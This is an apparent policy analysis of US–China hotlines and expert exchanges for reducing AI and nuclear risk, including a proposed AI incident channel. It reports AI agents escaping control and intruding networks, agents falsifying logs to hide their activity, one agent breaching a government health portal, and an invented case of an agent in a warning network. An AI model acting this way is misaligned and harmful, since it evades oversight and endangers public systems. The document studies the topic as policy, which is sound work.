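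In 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. The centres mainly handled routine messages. A protocol in the United Nations library lists the missile-launch notices they had to send, and a later agreement, reprinted by Russian Life (2009), extended the system to tests of long-range missiles. Under New START the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. From this traffic, staff at both ends knew that the equipment worked and that someone was reading the messages.

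The closest precedent for a hotline about AI incidents is a 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for warnings about cyberattacks. In October 2016 President Barack Obama warned President Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters lists this as a use of the leaders' hotline, though American press accounts said the message went through the centres. Russia denied involvement, and a channel designed to clear up misunderstandings is much less useful when one side thinks it already knows what happened.

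### The US–China record

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998. A year later, during the war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Bill Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call for about a week.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. It took the American ambassador about 12 hours to reach a Chinese official who would discuss the collision, and China held the crew for 11 days. The Carnegie Endowment lists the collision and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 among the cases in which Chinese officials suspended crisis communication.

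One explanation for the silence is that Chinese officers and diplomats cannot say anything until the leadership has settled on a position. Another is that Beijing withholds contact to show anger or to put pressure on Washington. Both are probably true to some extent. Better procedures could let a duty officer confirm basic facts without waiting for the leadership, but they would do little when Beijing is withholding contact on purpose.

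The two defence ministries agreed on their own secure telephone link in 2008, but the rules they added in 2015 can make it slow to use. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), the side that wants to talk should normally give 48 hours' notice and send a written proposal with the names and titles of both speakers, the reason for the call, a preferred time and an alternative. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and may decline. In a crisis, either side can ask for a call without notice and offer a substitute if the right official is unavailable, but the rules set no shorter deadline for answering. The arrangement is voluntary, so a government could refuse every call without breaking the rules.

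Direct military contact has probably helped at least once. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley later told Congress that intelligence suggested the Chinese feared an American attack, and that he had called to reassure them that none was coming. This is good evidence that a call can be worth making, but weaker evidence that one would help in a real emergency, because nobody had died and Li risked little by answering.

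Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022 over the House speaker's visit to Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post. China's public announcement at the time cancelled meetings between commanders and talks on defence policy and safety at sea, but did not mention the hotline. In practice, the hotline did not help much. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister the same day. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

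Military contacts were still largely frozen that summer. USIP's *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit* describes a Chinese fighter flying dangerously close to an American plane over the South China Sea and a Chinese warship cutting across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait. It was unclear how the two sides would have communicated if either encounter had caused a collision.

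The contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, though UA.News says the two sides have made only limited use of the restored line. In late summer 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers Taiwan. Robson (2026) reports that Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official, said in July that communication between the two armed forces was "stronger than it has been in years". Communication may have improved, but no deadly incident has tested it.

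The Soviet Union kept its hotlines with the United States open partly because it wanted them as much as the United States did. China's interest in hotlines is less certain. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, told the South China Morning Post that nobody wants a collision, but that if Americans want to avoid accidents, they should stop flying near China or do it less. He also said it was unclear how the two countries would resolve a crisis caused by a collision, which seems to be a reason to have a working hotline.

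### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments have each published only one sentence on the AI incident channel, and most of the detail comes from Bessent. On 21 September he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and would next discuss protocols to agree on the leading dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He gave uncontrollable agents and hacking by non-state groups as examples. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* quotes him as wanting "constant communications", which suggests more than an emergency telephone line. The Standard's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he spoke of a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

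In September, neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, as VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* pointed out. No public answer to any of them has appeared since.

The military memorandum on crisis communication is a separate project. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, says that Beijing proposed it in September and is keen to finish it. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. Beijing's proposal is unusual, since Washington has more often asked for crisis arrangements while Beijing has held back. Beijing may hope that a text on "prevention" will restrict American patrols near its coast, which would help explain the disagreement in Washington, but no draft is public.

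A working group of the US and Chinese armed forces met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November in Washington to discuss crisis communication. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry said they also discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither account mentions AI or nuclear weapons.

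Experts cited by Kommersant consider the group too junior to handle a major crisis. They say existing arrangements suit collisions at sea or in the air, but not a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. The maritime talks do function, though. At their November meeting in Shanghai, officers reviewed the year's compliance with the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

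| | AI incident channel | Defence telephone link | Military memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Agreed; no public sign that it operates | Exists; little used | No signing announced |
| Who runs it | Not published | The two defence ministries | Not published |
| What justifies a message | An "incident", not defined | A military crisis | Not published |
| Deadline for answering | Not published | 24 hours, with no shorter limit in a crisis | Not published |
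| Duty to take a call | Not published | None | Not published |
| Link to the other lines | Not published | None published for AI | Not published |

Neither of the new arrangements appears to have begun operating. In November Bessent was still describing the AI incident channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on a speech of 5 December, says that neither side has announced whether the channel is working. It could still exist, since governments sometimes test such equipment without announcing it. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* reported on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting that the memorandum's procedures, the officials responsible and each side's obligations were unpublished. The published results of that meeting do not mention the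 memorandum being signed.

### What a useful channel would need

The two governments first need to decide which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

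These thresholds would produce very different numbers of messages. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents in the two countries break into 2,000 systems a year. Reporting every case would mean five or six messages a day, and an urgent one might get lost. If only one case in 200 caused serious harm, Chan's threshold would produce ten messages a year. Senior officials could read all of them, but the staff would get little practice. A sensible arrangement might send urgent warnings at once and put lesser incidents in a monthly report, which would also keep the line in regular use.

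The channel would have to carry two kinds of message. A government could admit that an AI agent from its own country may have escaped and tell the other side what to look for, or it could ask whether the other side recognises an intruder it has found. A warning of an escape could prevent a crisis, but a government can send one only if it knows about the escape. Triolo therefore thinks both countries must first require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. That requirement would still not cover criminals or anyone else who runs an openly available model on rented computers.

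Text would suit these messages better than a telephone call, for some of the same reasons that the US–Soviet hotline used text in 1963. AI can now imitate an official's voice, but text sent over a dedicated encrypted circuit is much harder to forge. Text can also carry the exact information engineers need, such as the addresses of the computers an agent is using and a sample of its code. The two governments could agree in advance on a form with numbered fields in English and Chinese. A duty officer could then report that an agent was still active without waiting for a translator.

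A warning also has to reach the right people inside the receiving government. In January 1995 Russian radar crews reported a possible missile attack when Norway launched a research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews. A message about an AI agent in a warning network could also fail to reach the right people if it arrived at the US Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI talks, and an official there had to find someone at Strategic Command. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders. That requires a connection to the presidents and the armed forces, and neither government has announced one.

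### An invented case: an AI agent in a warning network

In this invented case, China has spent six days stopping ships bound for Taiwan, and American carriers are on their way. Technicians at a ground station that relays data from US warning satellites find an intruder in their network. It is writing new tools as it meets obstacles, so they suspect an AI agent. One of the station's three data feeds has stopped. The intruder's traffic leads to rented servers in Singapore, which a company in Shenzhen has paid for.

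Suppose first that there is no AI incident channel. The officers in charge suspect the Chinese military, which would benefit if American warning failed. They disconnect the station to contain the intruder, which also cuts off the other two feeds. Commanders put bombers on alert and order submarines in port to sail. After three hours, the US embassy in Beijing delivers a protest to an official who promises to pass it on.

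Two hours later, Chinese satellites photograph the submarines leaving. China's leaders know they ordered no intrusion, and the protest looks to them like an excuse for an attack. They disperse their mobile missiles. The dispersal looks to American analysts like the next step in a plan that began with the intrusion.

Nobody has fired a shot. The United States still has other satellites and its radars, and the presidents could phone each other. Engineers would most likely trace the agent eventually, and both sides could stand down. But until then, each government would think an attack far more likely than it had the day before, and would more readily believe a false alarm.

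Now suppose the channel exists and works. Twenty minutes after the discovery, an American duty officer sends Beijing a form reporting that an AI agent is active in a government network. The officer includes the server addresses and a code sample, and asks whether China recognises the agent and can stop it. A Chinese officer acknowledges the message within ten minutes and contacts the company in Shenzhen. Two hours later, Beijing replies that the company lost control of the agent during a security test, and sends a command that should shut it down. American engineers try the command on an isolated copy before using it on the network. The agent stops, the feeds return, and the bombers stay where they are.

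The command is more convincing than an apology because the engineers can test it. It would not prove that the Chinese military was innocent, since whoever planted an agent on purpose would probably have the command too. But a government about to attack would have little reason to give up its access to the American warning network.

China might instead reply that the agent was not Chinese. That would help less, unless Chinese technicians had found the same code in a Chinese port or hospital and could send a copy, which would give both governments reason to suspect criminals or another country. Even a promise to investigate might persuade American commanders to wait a few hours before moving their forces.

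It is doubtful that the duty officer would send the form at all. Sending it could reveal to a rival, in the middle of a crisis, that American warning systems had been damaged. Leaving out the name of the network would protect that secret but might make the message seem less urgent in Beijing. The officer would need authority to send it without a long debate in Washington, and the two governments would have to settle that well before any crisis.

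### Where the channel could fail

Judging by its past behavior, China might not answer the American message. That could be worse than having no channel, because officers who expected a reply within ten minutes might take silence as a sign of guilt. Frequent test messages, as on the 1963 link, would at least show whether the equipment was working. Beijing would also have to let a duty officer acknowledge a warning and share technical facts before the leadership had decided what to say. Junior Chinese officials have little freedom of this kind, so this may be the hardest part of the design to agree on.

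Beijing might answer promptly and honestly that it did not know where the agent came from, which is quite likely in the first few hours. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to try to hide their activity. A government that passed on such logs in good faith would be sending false evidence. VOA also reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal, so agents have already entered a foreign government's systems. Such an agent is easier to trace when a large company built it and has kept good records.

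American officials might not believe a true answer from Beijing, especially if it blamed a private company. Their trust would depend partly on Beijing's past reports. If Beijing had reported a dozen minor incidents over the previous two years, and American engineers had confirmed each one, its next report would deserve more attention. This is another reason to exchange routine messages, and to start while relations are fairly good.

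A government could also use that trust to deceive its rival. It could break into a warning network and then blame a runaway AI agent to delay the response. A channel for AI accidents would make this lie more believable, because the other side would already accept that such accidents happen. A government could also send false alerts to learn how its rival responds and which systems the rival watches most closely.

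The channel can still be useful despite these dangers, but they limit how far anyone should rely on it. A reassuring message should never lead officers to ignore a radar that shows incoming missiles, but it can be a good reason to postpone dispersing forces or retaliating against a network when delay carries little risk. Chinese leaders who feared losing their missiles would find it harder to wait.

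Beijing might also close the channel during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, before anyone needed it. In a confrontation over Taiwan, the US Treasury would probably be preparing sanctions against China while it was supposed to be exchanging warnings with Beijing. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that whether it survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

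Separating the hotline from the AI Dialogue would help, because cancelling a meeting would then not close the line. The two governments could promise in writing to keep it open during disputes and leave its operation to technical staff. Beijing could still break that promise, but it would gain less from cutting off a line the public never sees than from cancelling a minister's visit.

Other countries' hotlines to China could serve as a backup. Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called on 5 December for crisis hotlines between the West and China. If Beijing stopped taking American calls, London might still be able to pass on a sample of code. A relayed message would take longer, and Beijing might doubt Britain's neutrality in a war over Taiwan, but Chinese engineers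 could test the code regardless of who sent it.

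## Technical exchange between officials and between experts

A hotline helps only once something has gone wrong. American and Chinese specialists could meet before a crisis and teach each other how to make AI fail less often when it is used to detect missiles or advise leaders. Each country would protect itself by helping the other, since a false alarm in Beijing could lead to a nuclear strike that kills millions of Americans. But sharing these methods may also strengthen the rival's forces or reveal secrets.

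### Weapon locks as a precedent

In the early 1960s the United States faced a similar choice about whether to keep a safety technology secret. Its engineers had developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the right number from arming a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, which a rogue officer or allied troops might otherwise have been able to use. His administration also decided to discuss the idea with the Soviet Union. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a public speech describing the American approach to preventing unauthorised use.

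The Americans shared the principle behind the locks but not the codes or the circuits. A lock would not make a Soviet missile more accurate, and knowing that American weapons had locks did not help anyone open one. The Soviet Union later used its own blocking devices, though it might have built them anyway, since it had always kept its officers under tight control. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites US–Soviet work to prevent unintended detonations as evidence that rivals can cooperate even on matters tied to their competition.

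In the 1990s Chinese scientists reportedly asked the United States about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration declined to help because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did work together then on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, until allegations of Chinese espionage ended the programme.

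A country can safely share some advice about AI with a rival. For example, the advice to keep one check that uses no machine learning is useful to the rival, and the check still works when the rival knows about it. Other advice is riskier to share, because a neural network that tells missile plumes from clouds may be easier to fool once the rival knows how engineers trained and tested it.

### Definitions

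Definitions are the easiest thing to share, and experts have already begun sharing them. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. The participants soon found that without agreed definitions they could not be sure what the other side meant. Each team wrote its own list of definitions so that readers could compare the two, and they did not try to settle on one meaning for each term.

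Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American team's definitions. The team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The Chinese team published its first list as Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

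The differences could matter in an agreement. In the Chinese list, "weapons and equipment" includes technical equipment that troops use to support combat, which would probably cover a missile-warning radar. The American list defines a weapon system as a weapon plus whatever it needs to be self-sufficient. A missile can fly without the radar, so an American might think a ban on AI in "weapons" left the radar out. If the United States then used AI in the radar, a Chinese officer might accuse it of cheating.

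The glossary's American entry on "meaningful human control" is stricter than the human-control pledge. It requires people to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to know that their action is lawful. The weapon must also be well tested and its operators properly trained. If both governments read the pledge this way, a leader who ordered a launch within a minute, based on one processed alert, would arguably break it. But the glossary has no official standing, and a government that wants to keep launch on warning has a reason not to adopt that definition.

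Armed forces could share general terms like these fairly freely but would not share the rules for applying them, such as how certain a warning must be before officers treat it as confirmed.

### Methods of testing

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and other members of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, Colin Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their principles for testing military AI and describe how they document the process, without handing over code. Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden and leads the American team in the talks.

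Such a principle can be specific. Two warning systems that share one false alarm in a hundred are much less reliable together than they appear. To have a 95% chance of finding a shared false alarm, testers must provoke about 300 false alarms in the first system and check whether the second repeats any of them, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. An American engineer could recommend this test to a Chinese engineer and advise having a separate team invent the misleading signals used in it. The American would not have to reveal any of the US signals or how the US systems performed.

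Officers can test a language model that advises military staff just as simply, by asking it the same question several times. If the model gives a dangerous answer a quarter of the time, an officer who asks once will probably not see it, but one who asks ten times has a 94% chance of seeing it at least once. Either military could recommend this test to the other without losing anything.

No military would share test results that list the signals that fooled its warning system, because an attacker could use them to imitate or hide a missile. Nor would it share its training data or sensor settings. Singer similarly thinks that, for commercial models, the governments can compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, but should not disclose the prompts they use to extract sensitive information.

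Better testing also has a drawback that weapon locks did not. A government that trusts its warning system may be more willing to launch on warning, so American help could make that dangerous policy more attractive to Beijing. This would be a good reason to withhold help if China had not yet decided to build a warning system, but China is already building one, and the United States is probably safer if Chinese engineers test it properly.

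### Records of failures

Sisson sorts technical failures into errors that engineers can identify, errors they can't, and natural distortions of a signal. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, in which sunlight on clouds looked like missile exhaust, was a natural distortion. A shared record would list the type of sensor, the cause and how the mistake was discovered. Other countries with infrared satellites could then check their own for the same weakness.

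Kahl wants the two governments to agree on how to classify failures. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, replying in the same publication, proposes a detailed log of errors by type and effect. For failures that nobody can explain, he suggests regular reports on system decisions that differed sharply from what people expected. Such reports would be useful even within one country, because people can easily dismiss an odd result when it happens again if nobody recorded it the first time.

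No military would report a fault that it had not yet fixed. Even a repaired fault can be sensitive. An enemy who knew that sunlight caused false alarms at certain hours might attack at those hours, when officers were most likely to dismiss a warning. The two sides could leave out such details, or begin with old cases. The United States has published many documents about its false alarms of 1979 and 1980, with no obvious harm to its security. Experts can learn little about neural networks from old cases, though, and the most useful recent cases would probably come from less secret work, such as maintenance and logistics.

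### Functions to keep without AI

The two governments could also agree on tasks that AI should not perform. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun proposes dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and looking for the risks in each. Red lines could then apply to particular steps.

Lin's work offers a way to choose which tasks to keep without AI. Lin considers an AI application less risky if little depends on it, companies already pursue it commercially, people have time to review its output, and there are clear criteria for judging it. Operators should also be able to isolate it when it fails and limit the damage. Software that predicts when a pump will wear out does well on all of these, but software that confirms a missile attack does badly because so much depends on it, officers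 have only minutes to review its output, and nobody can test it on a real attack. A first list of tasks to keep without AI might therefore include confirming an attack, authorising a response, authenticating the order and releasing the weapon.

The list should name uses as well as programs. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which specialists discussed hypothetical AI tools for nuclear crises. The technical experts were more comfortable with an algorithm when staff treated its suggestions as ideas to check than when staff used it to confirm what they already suspected.

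Even sympathetic experts would have to negotiate the wording line by line. Sun writes that nuclear command and control must keep a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Accepting "on the loop" would allow more automation than the 2022 US policy did. He also warns that human control in many systems amounts to little more than formal approval.

Neither military would reveal where it already uses AI. A list of tasks forbidden to AI gives away less, though a government that crossed an item off the draft would show that it wanted AI to be allowed to do that task. Each side could instead write its own list, and both could publish on the same day, as the experts did with their glossaries. Lin doubts that governments will agree to limits they can't verify. But a government that doesn't use AI to confirm an attack protects itself from its own mistakes, whether or not its rival does the same.

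### A pledge not to attack nuclear networks

Kahl would add to the human-control pledge a promise that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control. Wehsener and colleagues suggest a related norm against data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or relies on. Forbidding interference by any cyber means would make more sense, because a false warning planted by a human hacker is just as dangerous.

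The two sides would exchange little beyond a promise not to attack each other's nuclear command networks. India and Pakistan have gone further with their nuclear facilities, which they agreed in 1988 not to attack, and they exchange lists of the locations each January. Washington and Beijing would almost certainly refuse to exchange lists of their nuclear command networks, because these would help the other side's hackers. Planners would then have to guess which networks the promise protected. The Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear and conventional networks would make this harder, and China might object that the United States was asking it to spare much of the ordinary American military command system as well.

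Intelligence agencies would also want to keep spying. A pledge could allow them to read data while forbidding them to change or block it, but defenders would still struggle to tell spying from sabotage.

The pledge would offer little reassurance in a crisis, since a government preparing a first strike would break it. It would do more good in peacetime. If agencies obeyed it and stopped planting sabotage tools in these networks, technicians would have fewer to discover during a standoff over Taiwan.

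### How the proposals compare

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), co-written by Kahl and published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the danger of a particular use of AI depends mainly on the role of humans, whether the AI could become a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. Washington could carry out five of the paper's eight recommendations without Beijing. The most useful of these is to develop criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. CNAS also recommends a comprehensive set of risk-reduction measures with China and Russia, but expects them to be hard to obtain.

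Wehsener and colleagues describe in more detail what such measures might be. The State Department's arms-control bureau sponsored their work for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. They propose limits on AI in certain weapons, shared standards, better communication and more education, and set out 12 scales that run from the easiest version of a measure to the hardest. The scale for testing, for example, starts with an official announcing that the United States will follow its own standards for nuclear systems and ends with an agreement among several countries, backed by inspections. The scales are a practical way to plan talks because a government that refuses the hardest version of a measure can still accept an easier one.

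Participants in the exercise disagreed about how much the United States should tell China about testing AI systems. A well-tested Chinese system would make nuclear war less likely, but too much detail about American testing could help China improve its weapons. Technical participants thought that countries could adopt open standards without exposing sensitive methods. Policymakers struggled with how to evaluate the AI systems at all, which suggests that each government needs to teach its own officials how to do this before it can teach officials from a rival country.

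Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. Researchers read them in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or the method of governance they discussed. Two authors independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

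| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
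| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The ranking is fairly encouraging for an exchange on testing, but less so for a shared record of failures, which depends on disclosure. However, most of these documents concern civilian AI, and two countries that agree a chatbot should be reliable may still be unwilling to discuss missile warning. The American sample also relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that talks on areas of agreement would not necessarily do the most good.

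The study recommends that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from non-state groups, and that they hold separate talks on commercial standards, leaving out national security. This is close to Bessent's plan for the AI Dialogue. The study therefore supports the current scope of the official talks more than it supports adding nuclear command and control to them.

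The Chinese proposals of 2026 are more cautious about military matters than Kahl's. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests "limited and localized" sharing of testing practices and safety information about algorithms, but only as a future possibility. Sun advises against rushing into technical cooperation between the armed forces. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, supports joint discussions of safety testing. According to aisafetychina, she has also proposed scenario exercises, held jointly or in parallel. In a parallel exercise, the two sides could each play through the same imaginary false alarm at home and then compare how their officers interpreted it, without showing each other any equipment.

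Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. She says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessment systems that the United States had defined alone. An American team that arrived with a finished testing manual would probably be received poorly, even if the manual was good.

### The unofficial talks

Experts can try out such ideas before officials have to take responsibility for them. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. The first round was that October, and there had been 14 by June 2026. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a transcript of a webinar with participants, Chris Meserole recalls that trust was very low at the time and talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals. The organisers thought that rules for AI, like nuclear non-proliferation rules, might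 begin between the two leading powers and then extend to other countries.

The teams have discussed how AI identifies targets, what data it learns from and how to keep it safe. They meet in neutral countries, though they met online during the pandemic. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they worked quietly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to take up the subject themselves.

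The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together computer scientists rather than security specialists. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley among the signatories of the dialogues' statements. The scientists have called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also want any system that crosses certain red lines to be shut down immediately. Their 2024 Beijing statement set red lines against AI copying itself without permission or deceiving regulators.

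These scientists know more than most diplomats about how AI models fail, so they would be well suited to developing a shared testing method. But in their statements they focus mainly on advanced AI escaping control, and much less on missile warning. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the scientists discuss how AI could help test other AI. This is reasonable, though Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises these dialogues.

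### Whether they helped produce the pledge

The order of events is the best evidence that unofficial talks influenced the human-control pledge. Before the official session in Geneva in May 2024, Brookings reported that both teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle at least six months later. At the webinar in January 2025, Kahl presented this as a source of pride for the participants. Qi says that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

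Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and credited the glossary. This is hard to believe, because the teams published the glossary only 11 weeks before the pledge and the American version has no entry on nuclear decisions.

The talks did not need to persuade the United States, which had adopted a broader version of the principle in 2022. Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office when it produced that policy and later joined the talks, so the American experts may have got the idea from their government.

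China's agreement is harder to explain, and the talks may well have helped. They let Chinese experts consider the principle for years before the United States asked China to accept it, and learn that it would not require China to disclose anything. CISS has good access to the foreign ministry, since a former vice foreign minister helped start the talks. But American officials were pressing Beijing directly throughout 2024, and Xi may simply have seen a way to appear responsible while giving up little. Everyone who credits the talks took part in them, hosted them or funded them, and no Chinese official has publicly said that they changed the government's mind. The talks probably made the pledge a little easier to reach, but the two governments might well have reached it without them.

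### What holds the experts back

The people who run missile-warning centres do not appear to take part in these exchanges. The publicly named participants are mostly academics, think-tank researchers and former officials, who can discuss principles but may not know what software their own country's warning system uses. A US law of 1999 also restricts official military exchanges. It forbids the Pentagon from holding any with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing certain subjects, including nuclear operations and reconnaissance. A meeting about testing principles might be lawful, but cautious officials would want legal advice first.

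Chinese participants mostly work for state universities and institutes and often need permission to meet foreigners, so they are unlikely to stray far from what Beijing would accept. They are therefore less inventive, but their public support for an idea is a useful sign that senior officials probably don't object to it. American participants are freer to speak, so their Chinese counterparts can't easily tell whether Washington would back what they propose. Reports of a bad meeting can also reach leaders, as may have happened after the unofficial nuclear talks in Shanghai in 2024.

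Travel has become riskier too. In 2018 and 2019 the United States cancelled the visas of some Chinese scholars who study relations with America. China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian think-tank analyst and former diplomat, in December 2018 and held him for almost three years. Meeting in Munich avoids some of these problems, but an engineer with a security clearance may still decline a weekend meeting with Chinese weapons experts to avoid being questioned about it afterwards.

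Xiao Qian said at the webinar that tension between the two countries had limited what the talks achieved. The talks also depend on private money from Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, an American foundation. Private funding lets them continue when the governments are quarrelling, but a donor can lose interest at any time. Testing a shared method on real software would also cost far more than a few meetings a year and need engineers whom only the governments or the large AI companies could provide.

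## Talks that include Russia and other states

Everything the United States and China have agreed about AI applies to only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. On 19 November 2026, after their own meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met Putin for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could in principle bring Russia into the discussion of AI.

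### The Shenzhen declaration

The full text, which Global Times printed as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. Three points concern United Nations reform, supplies of refined fuel and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

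Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." All five recognised nuclear powers repeated that sentence in January 2022, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put Russian nuclear forces on a special alert. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to what the United States, China or Russia would do in a crisis.

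The promised dialogue is newer but vague. The leaders set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. But China's foreign minister said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, so officials may at least discuss an agenda.

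Trump and Xi also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Trump spoke about cutting nuclear weapons, which Beijing refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller. Xi called for regular high-level exchanges and "mechanisms for crisis communication and crisis prevention" among the three countries, according to TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges*. The declaration does not include the mechanisms Xi proposed.

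A crisis mechanism that included Russia would not require anyone to count warheads, and it would suit an AI accident better than arms-reduction talks would. If an AI agent entered an American warning network during a standoff over Taiwan, Russia could have planted it or found the same code in its own systems. A three-way line would let Washington and Beijing ask Moscow, although Moscow would have reason to lie if it was responsible.

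### What the end of New START changed

The summit was the first meeting of leaders on nuclear arms control since New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the treaty lapsed without a replacement.

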